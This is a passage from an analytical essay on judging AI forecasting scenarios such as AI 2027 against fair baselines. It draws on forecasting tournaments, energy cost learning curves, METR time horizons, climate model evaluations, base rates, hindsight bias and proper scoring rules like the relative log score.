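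Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Comparing the Institute's participants only with the public would have made them look very skilful and would not have shown that a trend line did at least as well.

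The Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly along an existing trend.

A no-change forecast is hard to beat when events are unlikely, even for someone who knows the true odds. Suppose a tournament covers 20 independent events, each with a true chance of 5%. A perfectly informed forecaster says 5% every time and can expect a Brier score of 0.0475, while the no-change forecast of 0% can expect 0.05. The informed forecaster's skill score relative to the no-change forecast is therefore only 0.05. There is also a 36% chance that none of the events happens, which would give the no-change forecast a perfect score and a win over the informed forecaster.

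The participants sometimes expected slow-moving quantities to change more than they did. In 2024, plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes. The median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. A no-change forecast would have been off by no more than 0.01 million, unless the amount captured had fallen since 2022. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50.

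### The questions about AI

On AI, the participants made the opposite mistake. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH and MMLU are the competition-maths and exam-question tests from the Hypermind contest, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
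|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Their higher probabilities seem to reflect real knowledge of AI, but may also partly reflect a tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field. The climate results fit that second explanation. On those questions, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts worse.

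Both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad, but both beat the no-change forecast. If that forecast gave AI no chance of a gold medal, its squared error was 1, compared with about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, which gives them skill scores of about 0.05 and 0.16. People can lose to the no-change algorithm on the 38 questions as a whole and still beat it on the ones where something dramatic happened.

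The Institute's summary does not give the two algorithms' scores on the AI questions alone, which seriously limits what the tournament can show about AI scenarios. A defender of scenario writing can reasonably object that the algorithms may have beaten the forecasters on nuclear weapons and carbon capture but lost to them on AI. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey beat the no-change forecast on every AI test for 2025, which gives this objection some support. But the survey provides no evidence about the trend algorithm, which was the harder of the two to beat in the Institute's tournament.

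The accuracy of an algorithm that continued "the current trend" on MATH would have depended largely on whether someone fitted the trend before or after Google published Minerva, just as the tournament was getting under way. A trend fitted the day before would have been nearly flat, and its forecast far too low. A straight line from the August 2021 score through Minerva's would have been far too high, reaching 94% by spring 2023, when the best score was still no higher than 69.6%.

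Open Philanthropy pooled the AI tournament questions it had collected from Metaculus and found no evidence that the community's forecasts were systematically too high or too low. A scenario writer who always predicted faster progress than the crowd would have done well against the Institute's participants, who underestimated AI progress, but not necessarily against the Metaculus community.

### Tetlock's political experts

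Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and one of Karger's co-authors, had found much the same thing about politics in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected forecasts from 284 experts over almost 20 years. Each expert divided ten points among three outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was. In an example from the book given by Collins, the outcomes were economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

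The experts made some 28,000 predictions in all, according to an essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine. On average they were slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same. Tetlock also tested more elaborate statistical models, generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. These beat the experts by a much wider margin than the simple algorithms did. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, says the models did "vastly" better.

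Unlike the simple algorithms, the experts could read the news and knew the countries involved. At least some of them apparently used this knowledge to predict too many changes. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, says that the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, overpredicted change. LeCompte adds that foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, consistently beat them.

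Many AI scenarios are built around one big idea. In AI 2027, the idea is that AI will speed up AI research, and nearly everything after early 2027 follows from it. Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of this kind of forecasting, but they come from a field in which the status quo usually survived. In AI, the status quo has usually lasted only a year or two, so a forecaster who kept predicting change would often have been right. That still wouldn't show that the forecaster was more skilled than a trend line, which also predicts change.

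In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that experts know less than they think on some kinds of questions, and that on others they struggle to beat "minimalist benchmarks" such as simple extrapolation. He rejects some readers' view that his book proves experts are useless.

Graefe (2018), in *Predicting elections*, suggests that experts should do better when they know the situation well and get good feedback on the accuracy of their past forecasts. He thinks election forecasting appears to meet both conditions. AI test scores come close, since results arrive every few months. But a scenario writer forecasting the theft of model weights or the nationalisation of AI companies gets almost no feedback before the forecast date.

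There is also good evidence that some people beat baselines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers tracked accuracy systematically and identified individuals and methods that substantially outperformed baselines. So Tetlock's early result describes the average expert, and a particular scenario writer might be an exception. But they found the exceptional forecasters by scoring them on many questions, and no scenario writer's scenarios have been scored in a similar way.

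### Forecasts of energy costs

The cost of energy technology is a closer parallel to AI than politics is, because costs can change quickly and often follow a measurable trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Jing Meng and three co-authors, 2021) tested both approaches on six technologies. Expert elicitation means asking specialists for their estimates in a structured way, usually with a range as well as a best guess. The model-based forecasts projected trends using only data from before various past dates. The paper compared both kinds of forecast with the real costs in 2019.

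The trend forecasts used two rules. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

Wright's law: cost = starting cost × (growth in cumulative production)^−b

Moore's law: cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^years

Here growth is the factor by which cumulative production has multiplied, b measures how strongly production lowers cost, and r is the yearly rate at which cost falls. The forecaster estimates b or r from past data.

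The trend rules did better than the experts. The rules' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the real 2019 cost much more often. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a climate research centre that took part, the rules' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts were overconfident, with ranges that were mostly too narrow.

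But neither method did well. For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than the median forecasts based on either past data or expert opinion. Meng and her co-authors think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and social and market forces. They also warn against generalising, because the technologies were few and correlated and the forecasts covered at most ten years. If one policy made several of the technologies cheaper, the six results are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

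Battery price forecasts show the same pattern. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a 2025 paper on electric trucks, cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to battery packs costing about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends Wright's law instead, which fits past battery prices almost perfectly. But that fit doesn't show that the law would have beaten the experts, who had to make their forecasts before the prices were known.

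Wind power costs also fell much faster in the five years after a 2015 expert survey than the experts had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the expected costs for 2050 were 50% lower than in the 2015 forecast.

Experts may be more useful for providing inputs to a trend rule than for forecasting costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, and researchers use those ratings to estimate how quickly its cost will fall. Checked against the history of solar and onshore wind power, the method produced cost ranges that overlapped 83% to 100% with the real costs. This resembles Kokotajlo's account of his own advantage, which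 was knowing what to watch and then extrapolating simply. So a scenario writer's judgement could be valuable even if the resulting forecast is only a trend line.

### When growth changes speed

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows at a constant rate, but their forecasts differ greatly when growth speeds up or slows down. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on the past costs and production of 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts.

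Battery prices have fallen by about 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by about 60% a year. Together, these rates imply that prices fall by about 20% a year. If growth in cumulative production drops to 20% a year, Wright's law predicts that prices will fall by only about 8% a year, while Moore's law, fitted to the past, still predicts 20%. After ten years, a battery pack that costs $100 today would cost $42 under Wright's law and $11 under Moore's law.

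The same choice arises in AI, where a grader can extrapolate test scores against time or against the computing power that companies use. AI 2027 departed from a pure time trend when it pushed its dates back because it expected growth in computing power to slow. Graders could reach opposite verdicts on it depending on whether they used a time trend or a computing trend.

A forecaster who has chosen what drives progress must still decide how to model the learning curve. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 paper on the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, found that different defensible versions of the curve gave materially different projections, even with the same learning rate. The projections depend heavily on whether experience with one design or in one region is assumed to lower costs elsewhere. The Institute's participants had been too optimistic about hydrogen costs,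 among other quantities, but extrapolating the trend might not have produced a single clear alternative forecast.

An epidemic is an even harder test for a trend rule, because cases can go from rapid growth to decline within weeks, while a straight line drawn during the growth keeps rising. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) compared all the case-forecasting models that the CDC had collected with two baselines. More than two-thirds of the models failed to beat a no-change forecast, and one-third failed to beat a straight-line trend (Medical Xpress, 2024). The no-change forecast was therefore the harder baseline here, the reverse of the Institute's tournament.

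How far ahead the teams were forecasting also mattered. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) studied forecasts of COVID deaths in the United States during the first two waves. No team beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead, but some did three and four weeks ahead, particularly in the first wave. The teams' understanding of how the disease spread may have helped more at these longer ranges because the trend had more time to change. Combining forecasts helped again, as the simple average of all the teams' predictions was one of the best forecasts.

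A scenario writer could still be skilful despite these results. If AI progress speeds up sharply, as AI 2027 predicts for 2027, a trend line will miss the change, but someone who understands the cause might foresee it. The writer has to get the timing right, though, and will do worse than the trend line if the predicted acceleration doesn't come.

### From tournament questions to stories

Tournament organisers choose the questions, including dull ones about things that probably won't change, whereas scenario writers choose their own claims. This can make a writer look better or worse than a tournament would. A writer who knows AI well can leave out hydrogen and pandemics, but can also fill the story with claims that anyone could have got right by extending a trend line.

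Tournaments also give no credit for thinking of a question. Hypermind's forecasters estimated scores on tests that Steinhardt had picked, whereas Kokotajlo chose his own subjects, such as the argument over whether chatbots really understand anything. Raising that subject was useful, but it is difficult to give him credit for it because other people might have predicted the same argument if anyone had asked.

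Unlike separate questions, stories also connect events. In AI 2027, the theft of the model weights matters because the stolen system is good enough to speed up research, and the companies race because China is close behind. The Institute scored its 38 questions without testing whether participants understood which events would lead to others. Someone could do well on all 38 without a coherent picture of the future, or understand the causes well and still get most of the dates wrong.

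Scenario writers mostly can't benefit from combining forecasts. The Institute could take the median of its participants' forecasts for a test score, but there is no way to do this with 169 plots. AI 2027 could include averaged estimates of computing power or revenue, but it had to present one sequence of events. The tournament results suggest that a scenario's plot is likely to be less reliable than its numbers if many people contributed to the numbers.

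A good near-term record may also be weak evidence that a scenario's long-term predictions are right. The Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Accurate forecasters were about as likely as inaccurate ones to expect catastrophe. Thirty-eight questions are a noisy measure of one person's ability, and that noise would weaken any measured correlation, so the result doesn't rule out a real relationship. Still, someone who trusts AI 2027's account of human extinction because Kokotajlo was right about chatbots needs another reason to think that near-term accuracy carries over to long-term predictions.

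*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that forecasters can't be calibrated directly on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would test a scenario's early chapters much better than its later ones. The Institute's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, the year of AI 2027's catastrophic ending. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

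## How to choose a baseline fairly

A critic who wants a scenario to look bad can usually find a baseline that beats it, and an admirer can usually find one that loses. Five conditions make this harder:

| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The baseline uses only information that existed on the scenario's date | Hindsight passes for a simple rule |
| It forecasts the same quantity for the same deadline | A difference between two questions looks like a difference in skill |
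| The grader fixes the rule before looking at outcomes | The grader picks whichever rule gives the preferred verdict |
| The same grader marks both, by the same standard | Leniency towards one side looks like skill |
| The baseline answers every claim, including those about events | The comparison covers only the claims that come with data |

It is easier to grade the scenario and the baseline by the same standard if the grader doesn't know which forecast each claim came from. Before grading, a second person can rewrite all the claims in the same plain wording and shuffle them. This won't disguise a famous plot, but it should hide the source of most numbers and dates.

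Graders most often break the last condition, because claims about thefts and laws have no data series to extrapolate. If the baseline skips claims, its average score covers a different list from the scenario writer's, and an average depends heavily on how hard the list was. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), an account by the company FutureSearch of testing its forecasting software, recommends comparing two systems question by question for this reason.

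### A worked example with METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which METR expects an AI system to succeed half the time. METR pays people to attempt software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time people take on the task, h is the AI system's horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

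*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, rounded here to 60. Anthropic released that model in February 2025. A year later it released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Horizons grow by multiplying, so doublings are the fairest unit of error. A forecast of no change from 60 minutes was about 3.6 doublings below the actual 12 hours. The table compares six rules, and its last column gives the skill score of an imaginary writer who forecast 10 hours, missing by about 0.26 doublings.

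| Rule | Forecast for February 2026 | Error in doublings | Writer's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | 3.6 too low | 0.93 |
| Doubling every 7 months (models from 2019 to 2025) | 197 minutes | 1.9 too low | 0.86 |
| Doubling every 191 days (models from 2023 to 2025) | 226 minutes | 1.7 too low | 0.84 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 480 minutes | 0.6 too low | 0.55 |
| Doubling every 104 days (models from 2024) | 683 minutes | 0.1 too low | −2.5 |
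| Doubling every 70 days (SWE-bench Verified) | 37 hours | 1.6 too high | 0.84 |

Which baseline looks better depends on the unit of error. The 70-day rule misses by about 1,500 minutes and the no-change forecast by only 660, but measured in doublings, the no-change forecast's error is more than twice as large as the rule's.

### Which doubling times were defensible in April 2025

Every rule in the table was available when AI 2027 came out. The 7-month, 191-day, 104-day and 70-day figures are in the March 2025 paper. AI 2027 gave the 4-month figure, for models from 2024 onward, and predicted that doublings would get even faster.

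Kwa and colleagues treated the long trend, a doubling every 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249), as their main result. They had much less confidence in the recent trend because it rested on only six models. They thought the 70-day figure was probably too fast because people had underestimated how long the easiest SWE-bench tasks take. A careful grader in April 2025 would therefore probably have chosen a doubling time of seven months as the standard rule and about four months as the fast alternative.

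The 104-day rule turned out to be almost exactly right, but choosing it now for that reason breaks the condition that the rule be fixed first. Choosing the no-change forecast would be just as unfair, because nobody who had read the paper would have made it. I would give most weight to the 4-month rule when grading AI 2027, which started from that rate and added the claim that it would speed up.

A fair baseline can't use a doubling time measured after the forecast was published, even if the rule is simple. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later METR update, reports that horizons for models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months. Projecting that rate from February 2025 gives a horizon of nearly 11 hours, but most of its apparent accuracy comes from models that didn't exist when AI 2027 came out.

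AI 2027's time horizon forecast is hard to put in the table because it used a different quantity, the horizon at 80% reliability. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader took the scenario's graph to show an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In the March 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still held, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 2.4 hours, and the graph was at least 0.7 doublings too high. This comparison applies only to the graph, which contained the error the authors later acknowledged.

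The AI Futures Project has also given two figures for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026. A central trajectory from the April 2025 model reaches about three working weeks, while a trajectory from the newer model, adjusted by hand to match AI 2027's speed, reaches about a year, a difference of roughly four doublings. A grader should use the April 2025 figure, since the newer model didn't exist when the scenario came out.

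### Deadlines and measurement error

A small change in the deadline can change which rule looks more accurate. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. With a deadline that month, the 7-month rule would have been about 0.75 doublings too low and the 104-day rule about 0.9 doublings too high. The 104-day rule, which looks nearly perfect in February, would have been slightly worse than the 7-month rule. Horizons jump when a company releases a model, so a smooth trend line can look good or bad depending on whether the deadline falls before or after a jump.

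The outcome is also uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The no-change, 7-month and 191-day forecasts all fall below that range, so the evidence against them is fairly strong. Because the other three fall inside it, we can't tell from this measurement which of them was best, and the imaginary writer's −2.5 against the 104-day rule means very little.

The starting and final values also come from different versions of the measure. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its original set of tasks and Opus 4.6 on a larger one. It also corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR published the 59-minute estimate before that correction and the 12-hour estimate after it. Lowering either value by 20% would shift every error by about 0.3 doublings, which matters for the 104-day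 rule but very little for the no-change forecast.

METR revised its plot again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks were needed because METR had called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the earlier set. A grader redoing the comparison should take both values from the same version of the measure, because mixing versions could make a change in the tasks look like progress in AI.

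Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would cover only certain kinds of work, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. The choice of whom to time can therefore matter as much as a year of AI progress.

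Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart or AI 2027 would suggest. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast the automation of research, but it doesn't change whose forecasts of METR's measure were right. Claims about real research work need a baseline built from data on that work.

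### The dispute over baselines in climate forecasting

Climate and forecasting researchers have had a similar argument about whether a no-change forecast is a fair baseline for a quantity that may be rising. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, proposed it as the benchmark for global temperature. They argued that temperature varies irregularly on every relevant timescale and that late twentieth-century changes were not unusual. Using annual records from 1850 to 2007, they found that no-change forecasts missed by an average of 0.18°C after 20 years and 0.24°C after 50.

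They then tested a warming rate of 0.03°C a year, taken from a 1992 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. From 1992 to 2008, the rate's errors were practically the same as those of the no-change forecast. When they applied the rate to 1851 through 1975, its errors were more than seven times as large as the no-change forecast's.

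The second test is unfair. The IPCC had projected that rate for a future with fast-growing emissions, not for the nineteenth century. Green and his co-authors considered the earlier period comparable because carbon dioxide was growing exponentially then too, but it started from a much lower level and grew far more slowly in absolute terms. By the same method, a critic could apply AI 2027's growth rates to AI in the 1970s and conclude that a no-change forecast was better.

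Their more basic request, that a complicated model should have to beat a simple one, was reasonable. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, Fildes and Kourentzes (2011) compared forecasts from a climate model at Britain's Hadley Centre with those from several statistical methods, including no-change forecasts, trend methods, and neural networks. The statistical methods did well over the horizons tested, which ran up to about a decade. Fildes and Kourentzes still recommended combining the two approaches, because the physical model contains information about causes that a temperature series lacks.

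They also used encompassing tests, which would suit AI scenarios. An encompassing test asks whether one forecast adds anything to another. In its simplest form, the grader finds the weight w that makes this mixture most accurate over many forecasts:

combined forecast = w × scenario + (1 − w) × baseline

If the best w is about 0, the scenario adds nothing to the baseline. If it is clearly above 0, the scenario adds useful information, even if the scenario alone is less accurate than the baseline. Scenario writers who expect everything to happen too soon, but correctly predict which things will speed up most, might lose to a trend line and still do well on this test.

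### Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They compared each projected rate of warming with what happened after publication, and used no warming as the baseline:

skill score = 1 − |projected rate − observed rate| ÷ |observed rate|

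A forecast of no change was a stronger baseline for the oldest climate projections than it may seem. Global temperature had risen little, if at all, in the three decades before 1970, so extending the recent trend would have given about the same forecast. By 2007 the world had been warming for decades, and a trend line would have been much harder to beat than no change. Beating the no-change baseline is therefore stronger evidence of skill for the 1970s modellers than for those of the 2000s.

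Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. The others could have failed because the modellers assumed the wrong future emissions or because they miscalculated how the climate would respond. To separate these errors, Hausfather and his colleagues compared warming per unit of forcing, where forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance from greenhouse gases and other causes. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

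The best-known example is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about half, which gives a skill score of about 0.5. Much of the error came from overestimating future levels of methane and of the industrial gases that countries were about to phase out to protect the ozone layer. The model's estimate of how the climate responds to a given forcing was much more accurate than its temperature forecast.

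A grader could do the same with an AI scenario that depends on spending. Suppose a writer predicts that the computing power used for training will double four times, and that each doubling will double the time horizon. The forecast is four doublings of the horizon. In reality, computing power doubles only twice and the horizon doubles three times:

| | Doublings of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4 |
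| Forecast with the real computing power | 2 |
| Outcome | 3 |
| Error from the computing assumption | 2 too high |
| Error from the assumed response | 1 too low |
| Total error | 1 too high |

The writer's two mistakes partly cancelled out, so the total error is smaller than it would otherwise have been. A grader who looked only at the total would also conclude that AI had progressed more slowly than the writer thought it could, when each unit of computing power had produced more progress than expected.

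The same approach works for claims that depend on policy. If a scenario says that China will merge its AI projects after the United States tightens export controls, and the United States doesn't tighten them, the grader should leave the merger claim ungraded but still score the prediction that controls would tighten. Otherwise writers could protect any claim by attaching a condition they expect to fail.

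Correcting a scenario's inputs before scoring it is fair only if the writer stated in advance how inputs affect results. Otherwise, the writer can blame any failure on lower spending than the scenario assumed. Hausfather's group had published emissions assumptions and model results to work with, but most AI scenarios contain only a story. If the scenario gets the real inputs, the baseline should get them too. A rule that predicts time horizons from computing power can use them, but a rule based only on dates can't, so it would be at a disadvantage.

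The separation will also be less clean for AI than for climate. Global temperature has only a small effect on emissions over a few decades, but AI companies raise more money when their systems improve. If spending fell short because the systems disappointed investors, a grader who corrected for low spending would excuse the writer for overestimating the systems. The grader should therefore report the original error next to the corrected one.

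### How pooling unlike claims creates apparent skill

A single baseline probability for a whole scenario can also make forecasts look skillful when they aren't. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes this problem in weather forecasting, where forecasters often pool results from many places and seasons into one score. In an artificial example, Hamill and Juras drew forecasts at random from the normal weather of two places with different climates. The forecasts contained no information about the weather on any given day, but the pooled scores showed positive skill, and the reported skill grew as the climates became more different.

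Suppose a scenario contains 50 claims that a trend will continue, of which 90% come true, and 50 claims that a dramatic event will happen, of which 10% come true. A writer with no special insight who gives every trend claim a probability of 90% and every event 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09. Half of all the claims come true, so a grader might use 50% as the baseline for each one, which scores 0.25. Against that baseline, the writer has a skill score of 0.64 for knowing only that trends usually continue and dramatic events usually don't happen. Against a baseline that also gives trend claims 90% and events 10%, the writer's skill score is 0.

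Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for groups of similar cases and then combining the results. For an AI scenario, that means at least scoring trends separately from events. Finer groups are better in principle, but a scenario with 40 claims would soon have too few in each group. Giving each claim its own baseline probability avoids this, if the grader has some way to get one.

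### Baselines for thefts, laws and other events

One source of such probabilities is the base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind happened in a stated past period. Take AI 2027's claim that China steals a leading company's model weights by early 2027. Suppose that a grader working with what was known in April 2025 finds five years in which such weights were worth stealing and no publicly known theft by a government. A forecast of 0% would be too confident after such a short record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives the chance that the event still won't happen:

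chance of no event in the next m years = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

Here n is the number of years without an event so far. For n = 5 and m = 2, the chance of no theft is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, so the chance of a theft is 25%. If the grader counts ten years without a theft, that chance falls to about 15%. The rule tends to give high probabilities for rare events because it starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely. It is still usable as a baseline because anyone can apply it without knowing the outcome.

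The harder problem is deciding what counts as the same kind of event. In August 2021, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. American officials had already limited sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020. If the United States imposes new limits on particular Chinese firms about once a year, the chance of at least one more by mid-2024 is about 95%. If the claim means a ban on advanced AI chips for the whole country, there are no recent examples, so the base rate is much lower. The grader has to decide what the claim means before checking it, and should report both figures if the wording allows either reading.

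A panel can weigh evidence that a base rate leaves out. The organiser gives panel members material from before the scenario's date and asks them for a probability on each claim. Adding plausible claims that the scenario didn't make helps keep the list from revealing what the writer expected. The panel's median then substitutes for a baseline of expert forecasts from that time.

### Hindsight in human and machine panels

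People in 2026 can't forget what has happened since 2021, and that knowledge can bias their judgment of what was likely. Baruch Fischhoff showed how strong this effect is in experiments published in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those he told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The effect is probably stronger with AI, because a panel would have lived through the events.

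Hindsight makes the panel too accurate, so the scenario writer looks less skilful than they were. An organiser could recruit people who have paid no attention to AI, but they would also know less than an informed person did in 2021, which would make the baseline too easy to beat. Hindsight can also affect the choice of material. Someone selecting 2021 documents today knows that language models mattered more than game-playing systems, and may include too many papers about language models. A mechanical rule, such as taking the AI papers that were most cited at the time, would reduce this bias.

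An organiser could use the Hypermind contest to measure how much hindsight affects a new panel's answers. The panel would see only material from August 2021 and forecast the best MATH score in June 2022. Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. If the new panel's median was 40%, hindsight would be the likely explanation, and its other answers would be suspect too. A median near 13% would be reassuring, although the panel might still remember other events better than it remembers test scores.

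A language model is much cheaper than a panel and can answer the same questions as often as the grader likes. FutureSearch tests its software on 1,907 questions that already have answers, and lets it search only a stored copy of the web from before each answer was known. This deals well with leaks through search, but a model can also learn the answer from its training data, which restricting search can't prevent. FutureSearch writes that "the future appears in no training corpus", which is true of questions that resolve after training ends but not of older ones.

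For a scenario from August 2021, almost every capable model was trained on text about the outcomes. The original GPT-4 is nearly an exception. OpenAI reported that most of its training data ended in September 2021, though the data contained a small amount of later material, and people trained its responses after that date. The original version might be a reasonable panel member if a grader could still get access to it, but the MATH test would be essential. For AI 2027, the grader needs a model whose training data ended before April 2025, and many more models qualify.

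Scenario writers can avoid most of these problems by recording a baseline when they publish their forecast. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She wrote that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours and that she had raised her figure in case progress had sped up. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low and expected more than 100. Because she had recorded both the trend and her adjustment in January, a grader can compare her forecast with the trend without having to guess either one.

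## How to credit bold correct calls without rewarding wild guesses

Even with a fair baseline, a grader has to decide how many points each claim is worth. Counting every hit equally lets writers score well by making safe claims, but giving more points for harder hits without penalizing misses lets them score well with wild guesses.

### Safe bets and long shots

The economist Bryan Caplan got the highest mark in Luu's review of futurists, 100%. Luu attributed this to Caplan betting against people who make bad bets and mostly making very conservative predictions. Steve Yegge, a software engineer whose general picture of the future Luu considered quite accurate, got 50%. Yegge may well have told his readers more about the future than Caplan did, but a hit rate doesn't measure how informative predictions are.

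Each of Caplan's bets has a built-in baseline, which is the forecast of the person who bet against him. Anyone who did so at even odds thought he would probably lose, so his record shows that he did better than those people on the questions they bet on. But he looks for people whose predictions he considers bad, which makes them easy to beat, so an ordinary expert might have won the same bets.

Arb's rubric has the opposite fault. A correct claim earns twice its difficulty rating, and a wrong one costs nothing.

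| Claim | Difficulty | Chance of coming true | Score if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 5 | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Safe claim | 1 | 95% | 2 | 1.9 |

A writer who wanted a high average score would choose the long shot, even though it will probably fail, because a claim of difficulty 5 has a higher expected score than a certainty of difficulty 1 whenever its chance of being right is above 20%. Arb found that its three science-fiction writers were right on 40% of hard predictions and 45% of easier ones. At those rates, a prediction of difficulty 4 has an expected score of 3.2 and one of difficulty 3 has 2.7, so a writer could have raised their average by dropping every easy prediction.

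### The relative log score

To discourage wild guesses, a score has to make bold misses expensive. The relative log score does this by taking the natural logarithm of the writer's probability for what happened, divided by the baseline's probability for it. If the writer gives a claim probability p and the baseline gives it b:

score if the claim comes true = ln(p ÷ b)

score if the claim fails = ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − b))

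The grader adds up the scores for all the claims, and a positive total means the writer did better than the baseline. A writer who copies the baseline gets 0 on every claim.

Suppose a writer gives every claim 80%:

| Baseline's probability | Score for a hit | Score for a miss | When the writer gains overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.08 | −1.50 | More than 42% come true |
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | More than 66% come true |
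| 80% | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.69 | Fewer than 85% come true |

The 42% is 1.50 ÷ (2.08 + 1.50). In the last row, the writer loses a little on each hit because the baseline was also right and more confident. So the writer can't build a lead by listing things everyone expected.

If the long shot has a 30% chance and the baseline gives it 10%, a writer who claims to be 80% sure can expect to lose 0.43 points, while one who says 30% can expect to gain 0.15. In general, writers can expect the highest score when they state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the property as critically important because it encourages honest and careful forecasting.

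The Brier score is also proper, but it gives little extra credit for correct calls that were nearly impossible according to the baseline. When a claim that the writer put at 80% comes true, the writer's squared error is 0.77 lower than the baseline's if the baseline probability was 10%, and 0.94 lower if it was 1%. On the relative log score, the same drop in the baseline probability raises the writer's credit from 2.08 to 4.38.

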